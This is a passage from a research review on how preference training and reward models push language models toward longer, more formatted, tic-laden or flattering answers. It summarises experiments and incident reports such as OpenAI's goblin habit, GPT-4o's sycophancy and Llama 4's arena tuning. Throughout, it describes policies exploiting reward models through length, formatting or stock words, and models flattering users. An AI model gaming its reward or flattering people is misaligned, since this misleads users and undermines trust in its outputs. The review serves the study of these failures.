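| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
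| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, 40M version | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

The reward model with the highest average in 2024 did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons, choosing the correct answer only 28.4% of the time in maths and 30.7% in programming. Some models in 2024 already favoured plain answers instead. SOLAR, for example, did better when the correct answer was the plainer one.

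Scores have improved greatly since then. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists Skywork-V2 Llama 8B at 92.8% and its own system, in which a language model follows a set evaluation procedure, at 91.5%. Much of the improvement probably comes from training data. Skywork-V2 Llama 8B is built on the same language model as the 2024 leader, but its developers trained it on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked or filtered. A reward model of similar size that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained on the older Skywork data scored only 42.4% on the hard comparisons.

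The new data also made the reward model better at recognising correct answers. Accuracy on normal comparisons, where style doesn't help, rose from 74.7% in one Llama model to 95.0% in the other. The gap between normal and hard comparisons shrank from 28 to 8.5 percentage points. This fits the theory that a reward model relies less on style when it can measure quality more accurately.

A high score on RM-Bench doesn't rule out other biases, because the benchmark varies only detail and formatting. Skywork-V2 Llama 8B scores well on it, but lost 27 points of accuracy in Fein and colleagues' test when the correct answer was hedged, and accepted the user's wrong suggestion 31% of the time. RM-Bench's styles also differ in content, since the concise answers to general-knowledge questions average 40 tokens and the detailed ones at least 350. A reader might prefer a full answer with one small error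 to a correct summary that leaves out most of the information, but RM-Bench always counts the correct one as better.

Benchmarks can also have spurious features. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench, a popular earlier benchmark, the final result is often in a box in correct maths solutions but after the heading "Answer" in incorrect ones. A reward model could do well on these questions by recognising the format. Top scores on RewardBench are also close to the maximum, so the benchmark is a weak check on whether a change to a reward model has harmed its judgement.

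All these tests use responses that researchers prepared in advance, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how a measured effect on the score will change a policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them. Reward models that did better on RM-Bench's hard general-knowledge comparisons produced policies whose ratings depended less on style. Across maths, programming and safety tasks, the correlation between a reward model's RM-Bench score and its policy's performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The result is promising, but four reward models are too few to establish how well the benchmark predicts what a policy will learn.

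## What happens when a policy is trained on these rewards

Counterfactual pairs can show that a reward model favours a feature, but measuring how far a policy will exploit that preference requires a training run. In *A Long Way to Go*, the first detailed study of this, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B, a small language model from 2023, on three kinds of preference data. For WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack used technical questions from Stack Exchange, with labels based on upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair, with instructions to be unhelpful in one of them.

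The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then trained a policy against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The average response grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

### How much of the gain is length

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. If the policy had improved in other ways, its 110-token responses, for example, should score higher after training than before. Gains within bins made up only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer responses, which already scored higher.

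The 2% figure is unreliable because few WebGPT responses from before and after training fell into the same bins. When the researchers tripled the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. The figure for Stack may be high partly because responses there were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

The calculation also counts useful additions as length. Given a WebGPT prompt about which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups" before training. After training, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then added a paragraph about why a magnet can't sort glass, cups or salt. On a prompt about why adults don't roll out of bed, training expanded a one-sentence answer about muscle memory to seven sentences, including a digression on medication for people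 who move in their sleep.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when a response has exactly L tokens, where L is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of the starting model, with average length in brackets.

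| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 untrained responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts per dataset, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the results for the learned reward and the length-only reward are indistinguishable. Anything the reward models learned from thousands of comparisons besides a preference for length made no measurable difference to these win rates.

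The judge was a set of 12 simulated annotators built from OpenAI models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that it may have a length bias of its own. But length alone can't explain its choices. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy but a lower win rate. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model, so the penalty may have pushed the policy to add descriptive detail instead. The study didn't use human raters, who might have disagreed with the judge about whether the result was better.

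### Attempts to hold length down

The researchers tried four changes to the training step: tripling the KL penalty, leaving out responses above a length limit, subtracting a length penalty from the reward, and rescaling rewards using their recent average and spread. This table gives each policy's average response length in tokens and its win rate against the policy from standard training.

| Change to training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
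|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard training | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Larger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Long responses left out | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |

With rescaled rewards, the WebGPT policy wrote about 100 fewer tokens and did almost as well, so the extra text seems to have added little to the judge's ratings. But every run in which the reward rose during training still produced longer responses than the starting model, and length still accounted for a similar share of the gain in reward. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward models were the main cause.

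The labels only mildly favoured longer responses. Always picking the longer response would match the label in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

The researchers tried three changes to the training data. Length balancing removes pairs until, for any given difference in length, the preferred response is the shorter one as often as the longer one. The second method adds mismatched pairs, in which a response to the prompt is marked as preferred to a response written for a different prompt. The third keeps about half the pairs, selected using an earlier reward model's confidence on each pair. The table shows each reward model's accuracy and the correlation between its scores and length.

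| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |
| Selected by confidence | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the preference for length but left the reward model's accuracy close to chance, so the model had apparently learned little else. Some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because balancing also leaves fewer pairs to train on.

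Balancing worked much better on Stack. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens per response, fewer than the starting model, and beat the standard policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model still strongly favoured length after balancing, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one. Adding mismatched pairs preserved accuracy on all three datasets, but the RLCD policy then wrote even longer responses than with standard training (112 tokens) and also won only 44% of comparisons.

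To find out where the preference for length came from, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which means the reward model never learned to tell the two responses apart. When the model was confident, it usually scored the longer response higher, whether or not it was the preferred one. The model seems to have learned to favour length from a small set of easy pairs and learned little from the others that could offset this, as the theory predicts when substance is hard to judge.

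The algorithm alone doesn't seem to make responses longer. Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy to be harmless, using a reward model whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and the policy's responses didn't get longer. Responses still grew under a different algorithm, DPO, going from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports a similar effect with human labels from MultiPref, where DPO added 96 tokens to the responses of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 68 to those of Llama-3.1-8B.

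### Planting a preference for formatting

Researchers can test causation more directly by adding a bias to the training data and checking whether the policy learns it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this with bold text and lists in *From Lists to Emojis*. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored several responses to each prompt, and removed all the pairs that contained either kind of formatting. They then added a few hundred pairs whose responses differed only in formatting, and labelled the formatted response as preferred.

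The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs for each feature.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Such a small share was enough partly because the researchers had removed all other examples of the formatting, so no other pairs contradicted the planted ones. Format was also the only thing that could explain the planted labels. In ordinary preference data, some formatted responses lose, which would weaken the bias.

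Best-of-n sampling modestly increased the use of bold text and lists. Llama-3-8B-Instruct used bold text in 42.8% of its responses and lists in 57.1%. When the researchers generated 256 responses per prompt and kept the one scored highest by a reward model with both planted biases, these figures rose to 51.9% and 64.4%. Most prompts would presumably have had at least one response with bold text among the 256, so a large bonus for bold text should have increased its use much more. The reward model often preferred bold text, but other differences between responses usually mattered more.

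Reinforcement learning had a larger effect. For these runs, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started with a model that rarely used bold text. They compared DPO on one batch of the model's responses with iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses after each of three rounds for the reward model to score. Both methods used 60,000 prompts in total.

| Training | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
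|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one batch | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100 and the odds of lists by 3.4, although this reward model preferred the two features about equally often in the test pairs (83% and 80%). How often a reward model prefers a feature therefore poorly predicts how much a policy will use it.

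It isn't clear how much of this increase came from the planted pairs, because the researchers didn't repeat the iterative runs with an unbiased reward model. They do report that a public model with the same starting point and a similar recipe used bold text in 41.5% of responses. Its reward model was trained on a larger collection of ordinary preference data, so a policy can learn to use bold text often without planted pairs. In the one-batch DPO runs that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even the reward model without planted pairs increased formatting, though the planted pairs increased it further.

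The iterative DPO policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. But GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's judge, preferred bold text in 89.5% of the researchers' test pairs, and adjusting for length doesn't remove this bias. Accuracy changed little on tests with checkable answers. It rose from 76.9% to 80.5% on grade-school maths and from 30.0% to 30.7% on harder maths, and fell from 63.4% to 62.8% on programming.

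A policy can also exploit an association that no one planted. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to attract heart reactions. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version of the chatbot began saying "bye" in turn after turn, even when the user typed gibberish.

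### One policy and three reward models

Wang and colleagues compared the effects of three reward models on a much larger policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They had trained one on the English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference and another on its multilingual part, and the third was an earlier Nvidia reward model. Preferred responses were 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones in the English parts, but only 4% longer in the multilingual part.

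The English reward model was also easier to mislead with length. On RM-Bench, both new reward models chose a concise correct answer over a concise incorrect one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect answer was more detailed, accuracy fell to 60% for the English model and 78% for the multilingual one.

The table shows the policies' average responses to the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by a language model.

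| Policy | Characters | Headings | Bold markers | List items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,020 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 62.4 |
| English reward model | 10,203 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual reward model | 2,946 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 69.8 |
| Earlier reward model | 3,558 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 80.7 |

Preferred responses in the data were at most 19% longer than rejected ones, but this preference led to a policy whose responses were more than three times as long as before. Much of the extra formatting came from the extra length. Per thousand characters, the English policy used over four times as many headings as before, but about the same amount of bold text and fewer list items. The policy trained with the earlier reward model, by contrast, used nearly twice as much bold text per thousand characters.

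The labels don't predict every change in the policy. In the multilingual data, preferred responses had 77% more bold markers than rejected ones, yet the policy trained on that reward used slightly fewer.

When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music in plain text, the English policy added an introduction to the notation, an explanation of its choices, a list of software and tips for composing. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could help a beginner, and that many of their general annotators may have been beginners in such subjects. But the added material includes the false claim that an apostrophe changes a note by a semitone, when it raises the note by an octave.

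The experiment doesn't isolate style, because the reward models' training data differed in language, task and annotators, and Wang and colleagues trained each policy on prompts from its own reward model's dataset. The scores are also hard to interpret, since the judge may reward length and formatting. Still, the earlier reward model produced about three-quarters of the English model's improvement while making responses only 18% longer, so most of that improvement didn't require responses three times as long.

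### What changes inside the model

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, examined which internal features a model relies on when it learns from preferences. They left the original weights of two Gemma 2 models unchanged and trained a small added component (an adapter) that could strengthen or weaken features found by a sparse autoencoder. Using descriptions of the features, a language model classified some as "style", including punctuation, lists and code formatting, and others as "alignment", including honesty, ethics and safety.

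Training increased style features' share of the active features and reduced alignment features' share. The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured how much of the improvement in training loss disappeared. In the 2-billion-parameter model, about 58% disappeared without the changes to style features, and about 1% without the changes to alignment features. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 21% and 6%, so most of the larger model's improvement remained without the changes to style features.

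Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", but the comparison leaves out most of what makes a response good, because features for facts, topics and reasoning generally belong to neither group. The sorting was also imperfect: a manual check found that only slightly more than half of the features labelled as alignment belonged there. The preference labels came from an existing reward model rather than directly from people.

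The adapters also damaged the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and sample responses from the smaller one ran words together. When the researchers trained new adapters that couldn't change style features, the larger model's win rate recovered only to 5.6%. The results are therefore better evidence about what lowers the training loss than about how a working chatbot learns its style.

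### Newer models and other causes of length

The same kinds of growth occur in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The average response length on Arena-Hard rose from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. When they rescaled the rewards to discourage unnecessary length, the model's benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its responses averaged 1,178 tokens. This gain was at least comparable to that of standard training, so the model did not need to double its response length to improve.

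A learned format can also override an instruction. *RLAR* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B policies trained with three conventional reward models scored zero on the GSM8K maths test. The prompt asked for the final answer after a row of hash signs, but the policies put it in a box, as a different maths benchmark requires. The paper also found that policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote responses 30% longer than those trained partly on rule-based rewards.

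*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tried to measure the effect of style by rephrasing a policy's maths solutions without changing the mathematics. Training against a model that scores each step of a solution had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. This suggests that about 43% of the gain depended on wording, provided that rephrasing doesn't lower scores for some other reason. The rest of the gain may not reflect better mathematics either. In one training run, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero. These reward models score mathematical reasoning rather than predict human preferences, but the rephrasing test could be used on both kinds of model.

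Reward models don't explain all growth in length. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that most of the growth during RLHF was in this reasoning. The reward model scored only the final answer, so it couldn't have directly rewarded longer reasoning. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), both the reasoning and the final answers grew longer during reinforcement learning. Its developers controlled this with length penalties and found that alternately tightening and loosening them improved accuracy. But Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting a single bias can redirect training pressure elsewhere.

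## Reports from deployed systems

Researchers who train their own policies know which reward they used, but only the developer of a commercial chatbot has that information. Developers tend to publish an account of the training only after people complain about the chatbot's behavior. Outsiders can count words and headings in its responses, but they have to infer what kind of training produced them.

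### Goblins in ChatGPT

The most detailed account from a developer is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't look alarming at the time, and OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates.

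The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced much of it to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. These figures imply that Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

Some of this came from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Nerdy's system prompt included a request for "playful use of language". But mentions had also been rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was a cause too. It took responses written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that had neither word. The reward that stood out was the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2%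 of the datasets examined, it tended to give higher scores to the responses with either word.

That figure counts datasets, and OpenAI didn't report how much higher the scores were. The responses also weren't counterfactual pairs. One that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. The word may have started as a sign of playful writing and then become an easy way to earn the reward.

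OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions increased in training samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

The habit also spread through reused outputs. Developers often fine-tune models on responses that language models wrote. If a reward has made goblins common in those responses, the next model learns to mention them before its own reinforcement learning begins. The KL penalty then gives little protection, because the starting model already has the habit. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

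OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even without Nerdy. OpenAI resorted to an instruction for Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception only for creatures clearly relevant to the request.

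This is good evidence that a reward meant for one setting can change a model's behaviour in others. OpenAI didn't report training the same model without the reward or without the reused outputs, so how much each contributed is unknown. It also didn't state whether the Nerdy reward was learned from human comparisons, and the reward could instead have come from a language model grading responses against a description of the personality. The case therefore shows that a policy learned a behaviour the reward's designers hadn't intended to reward, but not that people prefer responses that mention goblins.

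### Flattery in GPT-4o

User feedback played a part in an earlier episode at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting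 sycophancy.

Changing the weights of two rewards can reverse their combined effect. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 0.3 points for flattery and the thumbs reward adds 0.5. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.14 points. At 60%, it raises the combined reward by 0.02 points.

Thumbs data also differ from preference pairs in that the user rates one response, usually without seeing an alternative, and probably only some users click. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them may never see a franker one.

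OpenAI's checks before the release mostly gave good results. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it relied on the users' reactions. If users enjoyed the flattery, a larger A/B test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

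*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a research review, describes three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Validating advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

OpenAI described the restored version of GPT-4o as more balanced, which links the sycophancy to a particular update. But the rollback undid all of the update's changes together, including changes to how the model used memory and fresher data, so it does not show which change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update. Its admission that the A/B test was misleading is more convincing, because a company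 has little reason to invent such a mistake.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good.

### Llama 4 on LMArena

Three weeks before the GPT-4o update, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a rating of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena, for an "experimental chat version" that was different from the released model.

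After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, responses and votes. LMArena said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it was updating its policies. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". Meta told reporters that it tests many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

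The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's responses as consistently longer and more heavily formatted. Findeis and colleagues measured the difference by giving the same prompts to the public version and having their AI annotator compare the responses. The table shows their strength scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when the experimental version showed more of the trait.

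| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.97 |
| Bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| Enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Active engagement with the user | 0.95 |
| Formal language | −0.37 |
| Strict adherence to the requested output format | −0.14 |

A score of 0.97 means that the annotator judged the experimental version more verbose in about 98% of pairs. On the same scale, the preference for verbosity in Arena votes from 2024 was 0.16. The theory of amplification would predict this combination of a weak preference among voters and a much stronger tendency towards verbosity in a model customised for human preference.

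However, neither Meta nor LMArena explained how Meta had customised the model. Meta describes training Maverick with fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO. A change at any of these stages, or a system prompt, could have produced the chattier version. The contests also don't show how much of the 1417 rating came from style, because voters didn't compare the experimental version's responses with plainer versions of the same content.

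### Words that preference training may have taught

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, readers noticed that it overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Outsiders can investigate such a habit when a developer releases versions of a model from before and after it was trained on preferences. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the Base and Instruct versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. They gave each version the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts published in 2020 and asked it to continue the text, which produced more than two million words per version. The table shows how often some of the words appeared per million words.

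| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in a sample of this size, so the exact ratios are unreliable. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct stayed on the subject. The general pattern is still clear, since of the 814 words that were significantly more common in Instruct's text than in Base's, 813 were also significantly more common in Instruct's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

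The two versions differ in more than preference training, because Meta also trained Instruct to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe responses. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause of the overused words because nobody has linked the other stages to them, but their comparison can't separate the effects of the stages.

They therefore tested whether readers prefer these words. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from a list of keywords. The researchers discarded versions with notorious words such as "delve", which might have put readers off, and scored the rest by how many of the newly identified words they contained. For 30 abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them in Africa, because technology companies often hire annotators in the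 Global South. They excluded almost half for failing attention checks, answering too fast or completing too few comparisons, which left 4,039 choices.

Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test assumes that all choices are independent, although each person judged up to 20 pairs from the same set of 30. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split is within the margin of error. The tiny p-value reported for the regression comes from testing whether the share differs from zero instead of 50%.

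"Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word, but readers chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment, so it may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that readers had begun to associate the word with AI.

Even a preference as small as 52.4% could matter, because training can make a model use a word often for a very small increase in reward. But the experiment is only weak evidence that the preference exists. If it does, typicality bias, a preference for predictable wording, probably doesn't explain it, because Base hardly ever used some of these words. Juzek and Ward suggest that annotators skimming an unfamiliar subject may take such words as a sign of quality. Age or regional varieties of English might also explain the preference, and the experiment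 wasn't designed to tell these explanations apart.

Similar habits appear in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared human news writing with continuations by a language model, using 100,000 prompts per language. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), the model was GPT-4.1, and it overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages. If developers train a model mostly on English preferences, it would probably also overuse translations of the words it overuses in English. Text the model learned from before preference training could have the same effect.

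### Stock phrases in newer models

There is less evidence about whole phrases than about single words. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the "not X but Y" construction and names promotional writing on the web and preference training as likely sources. The paper describes its case for preference training as an extrapolation from the research on single words, because it doesn't compare models before and after that training.

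Some of the best-known habits have also faded. *SlopBench* (2026) compares models with human writers on 16 kinds of stock wording and punctuation in emails, essays, chat and social media posts. For six of these, including three of the most familiar, the median model was at or below the human rate in every setting that could be scored. Promotional words such as "elevate" were at least three times as common in model essays as in human ones, but in the other three settings models used them no more often than people did. A list of overused words therefore goes out of date, and one that fits essays may not fit emails.

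Outsiders may not know which version of a model they are measuring. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi replaced one of its models in September 2026 with a less repetitive version under the same name, so tests run before and after the change could have produced different results. They also found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

### Habits from examples and instructions

A model can acquire a habit without a reward. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. On consequential tasks, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and agreed with false beliefs more often. Fine-tuning for a friendly tone could therefore produce some of the same behaviour as a reward based on users' clicks.

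In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how often twelve models from five companies used em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. The models wrote essays on ten everyday topics without system prompts, so hidden product instructions can't explain the results. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per thousand words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2, with individual rates from 0.3 to 17.1. When Freeburg told the models to write plain prose without formatting, headings and lists almost disappeared, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per thousand words.

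Freeburg argues that models learn to use em dashes from web text written in Markdown, and that RLHF then increases or suppresses their use. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.5 em dashes per thousand words and the Instruct version used none, so later training can remove dashes as well as add them. But the companies' fine-tuning examples probably differ as much as their rewards do, and Freeburg's data can't separate the effects of the two.

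In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write 20,000 stories from minimal prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had someone called Elias.

The Allen Institute publishes OLMo 3's training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 in contemporary novels and 52.7 in the stories used for OLMo's later training. Of those 78,958 training stories, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. At least one of the words appeared in 3.0% of the stories in the fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

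Preference training could have turned these uncommon stories into the default. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it. Training on other models' outputs may also have contributed. Several OLMo datasets containing lighthouse stories have names that refer to R1 and QwQ, language models from other developers, so the pattern may have spread from one company's models to another's. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may also steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and towards safe stories about lighthouses.

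They didn't test these explanations. In the preference pairs, they counted the 11 words only in the accepted stories, so it isn't known whether the rejected stories had fewer lighthouses.

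## Training reward models to ignore style

Once OpenAI had traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward, it could drop that reward and filter the words out of its training data. A preference for length or lists is harder to remove, because every response has a length and some questions call for a list. Researchers have therefore tried to train reward models that ignore style while still learning from ordinary preference pairs. Some add pairs in which style does not predict the label, and others change the loss to penalize reliance on style. Many of these methods require the developer to name the unwanted feature in advance, and correcting for a feature can discard useful information if it correlates with quality.

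### Editing one response in a pair

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds edited copies of existing examples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it. Each new pair keeps the original label, so the response with jargon is still marked as rejected.

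Their sample sentences about exercise can illustrate this. Suppose labellers chose a response about heart health, bones and mood over one about blood pressure and body weight. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to mention "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 1.0 and the plain rejected one 0.6, but adds 0.5 for jargon. It ranks the original pair correctly but scores the rewritten response 1.1, above the chosen one. The loss on the new pair is 0.74. It falls to 0.51 if the model stops rewarding jargon, and to 0.34 if the model instead subtracts 0.5 for it.

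The loss keeps falling after the model has stopped favouring jargon, so training on such pairs can teach a model to penalise a feature rather than ignore it. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the researchers fine-tuned existing reward models only on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs. For structure and jargon, they mixed 750 pairs with 250 ordinary examples from Arena.

The table shows how the reward models changed on the counterfactual pairs that people had also judged, in percentage points.

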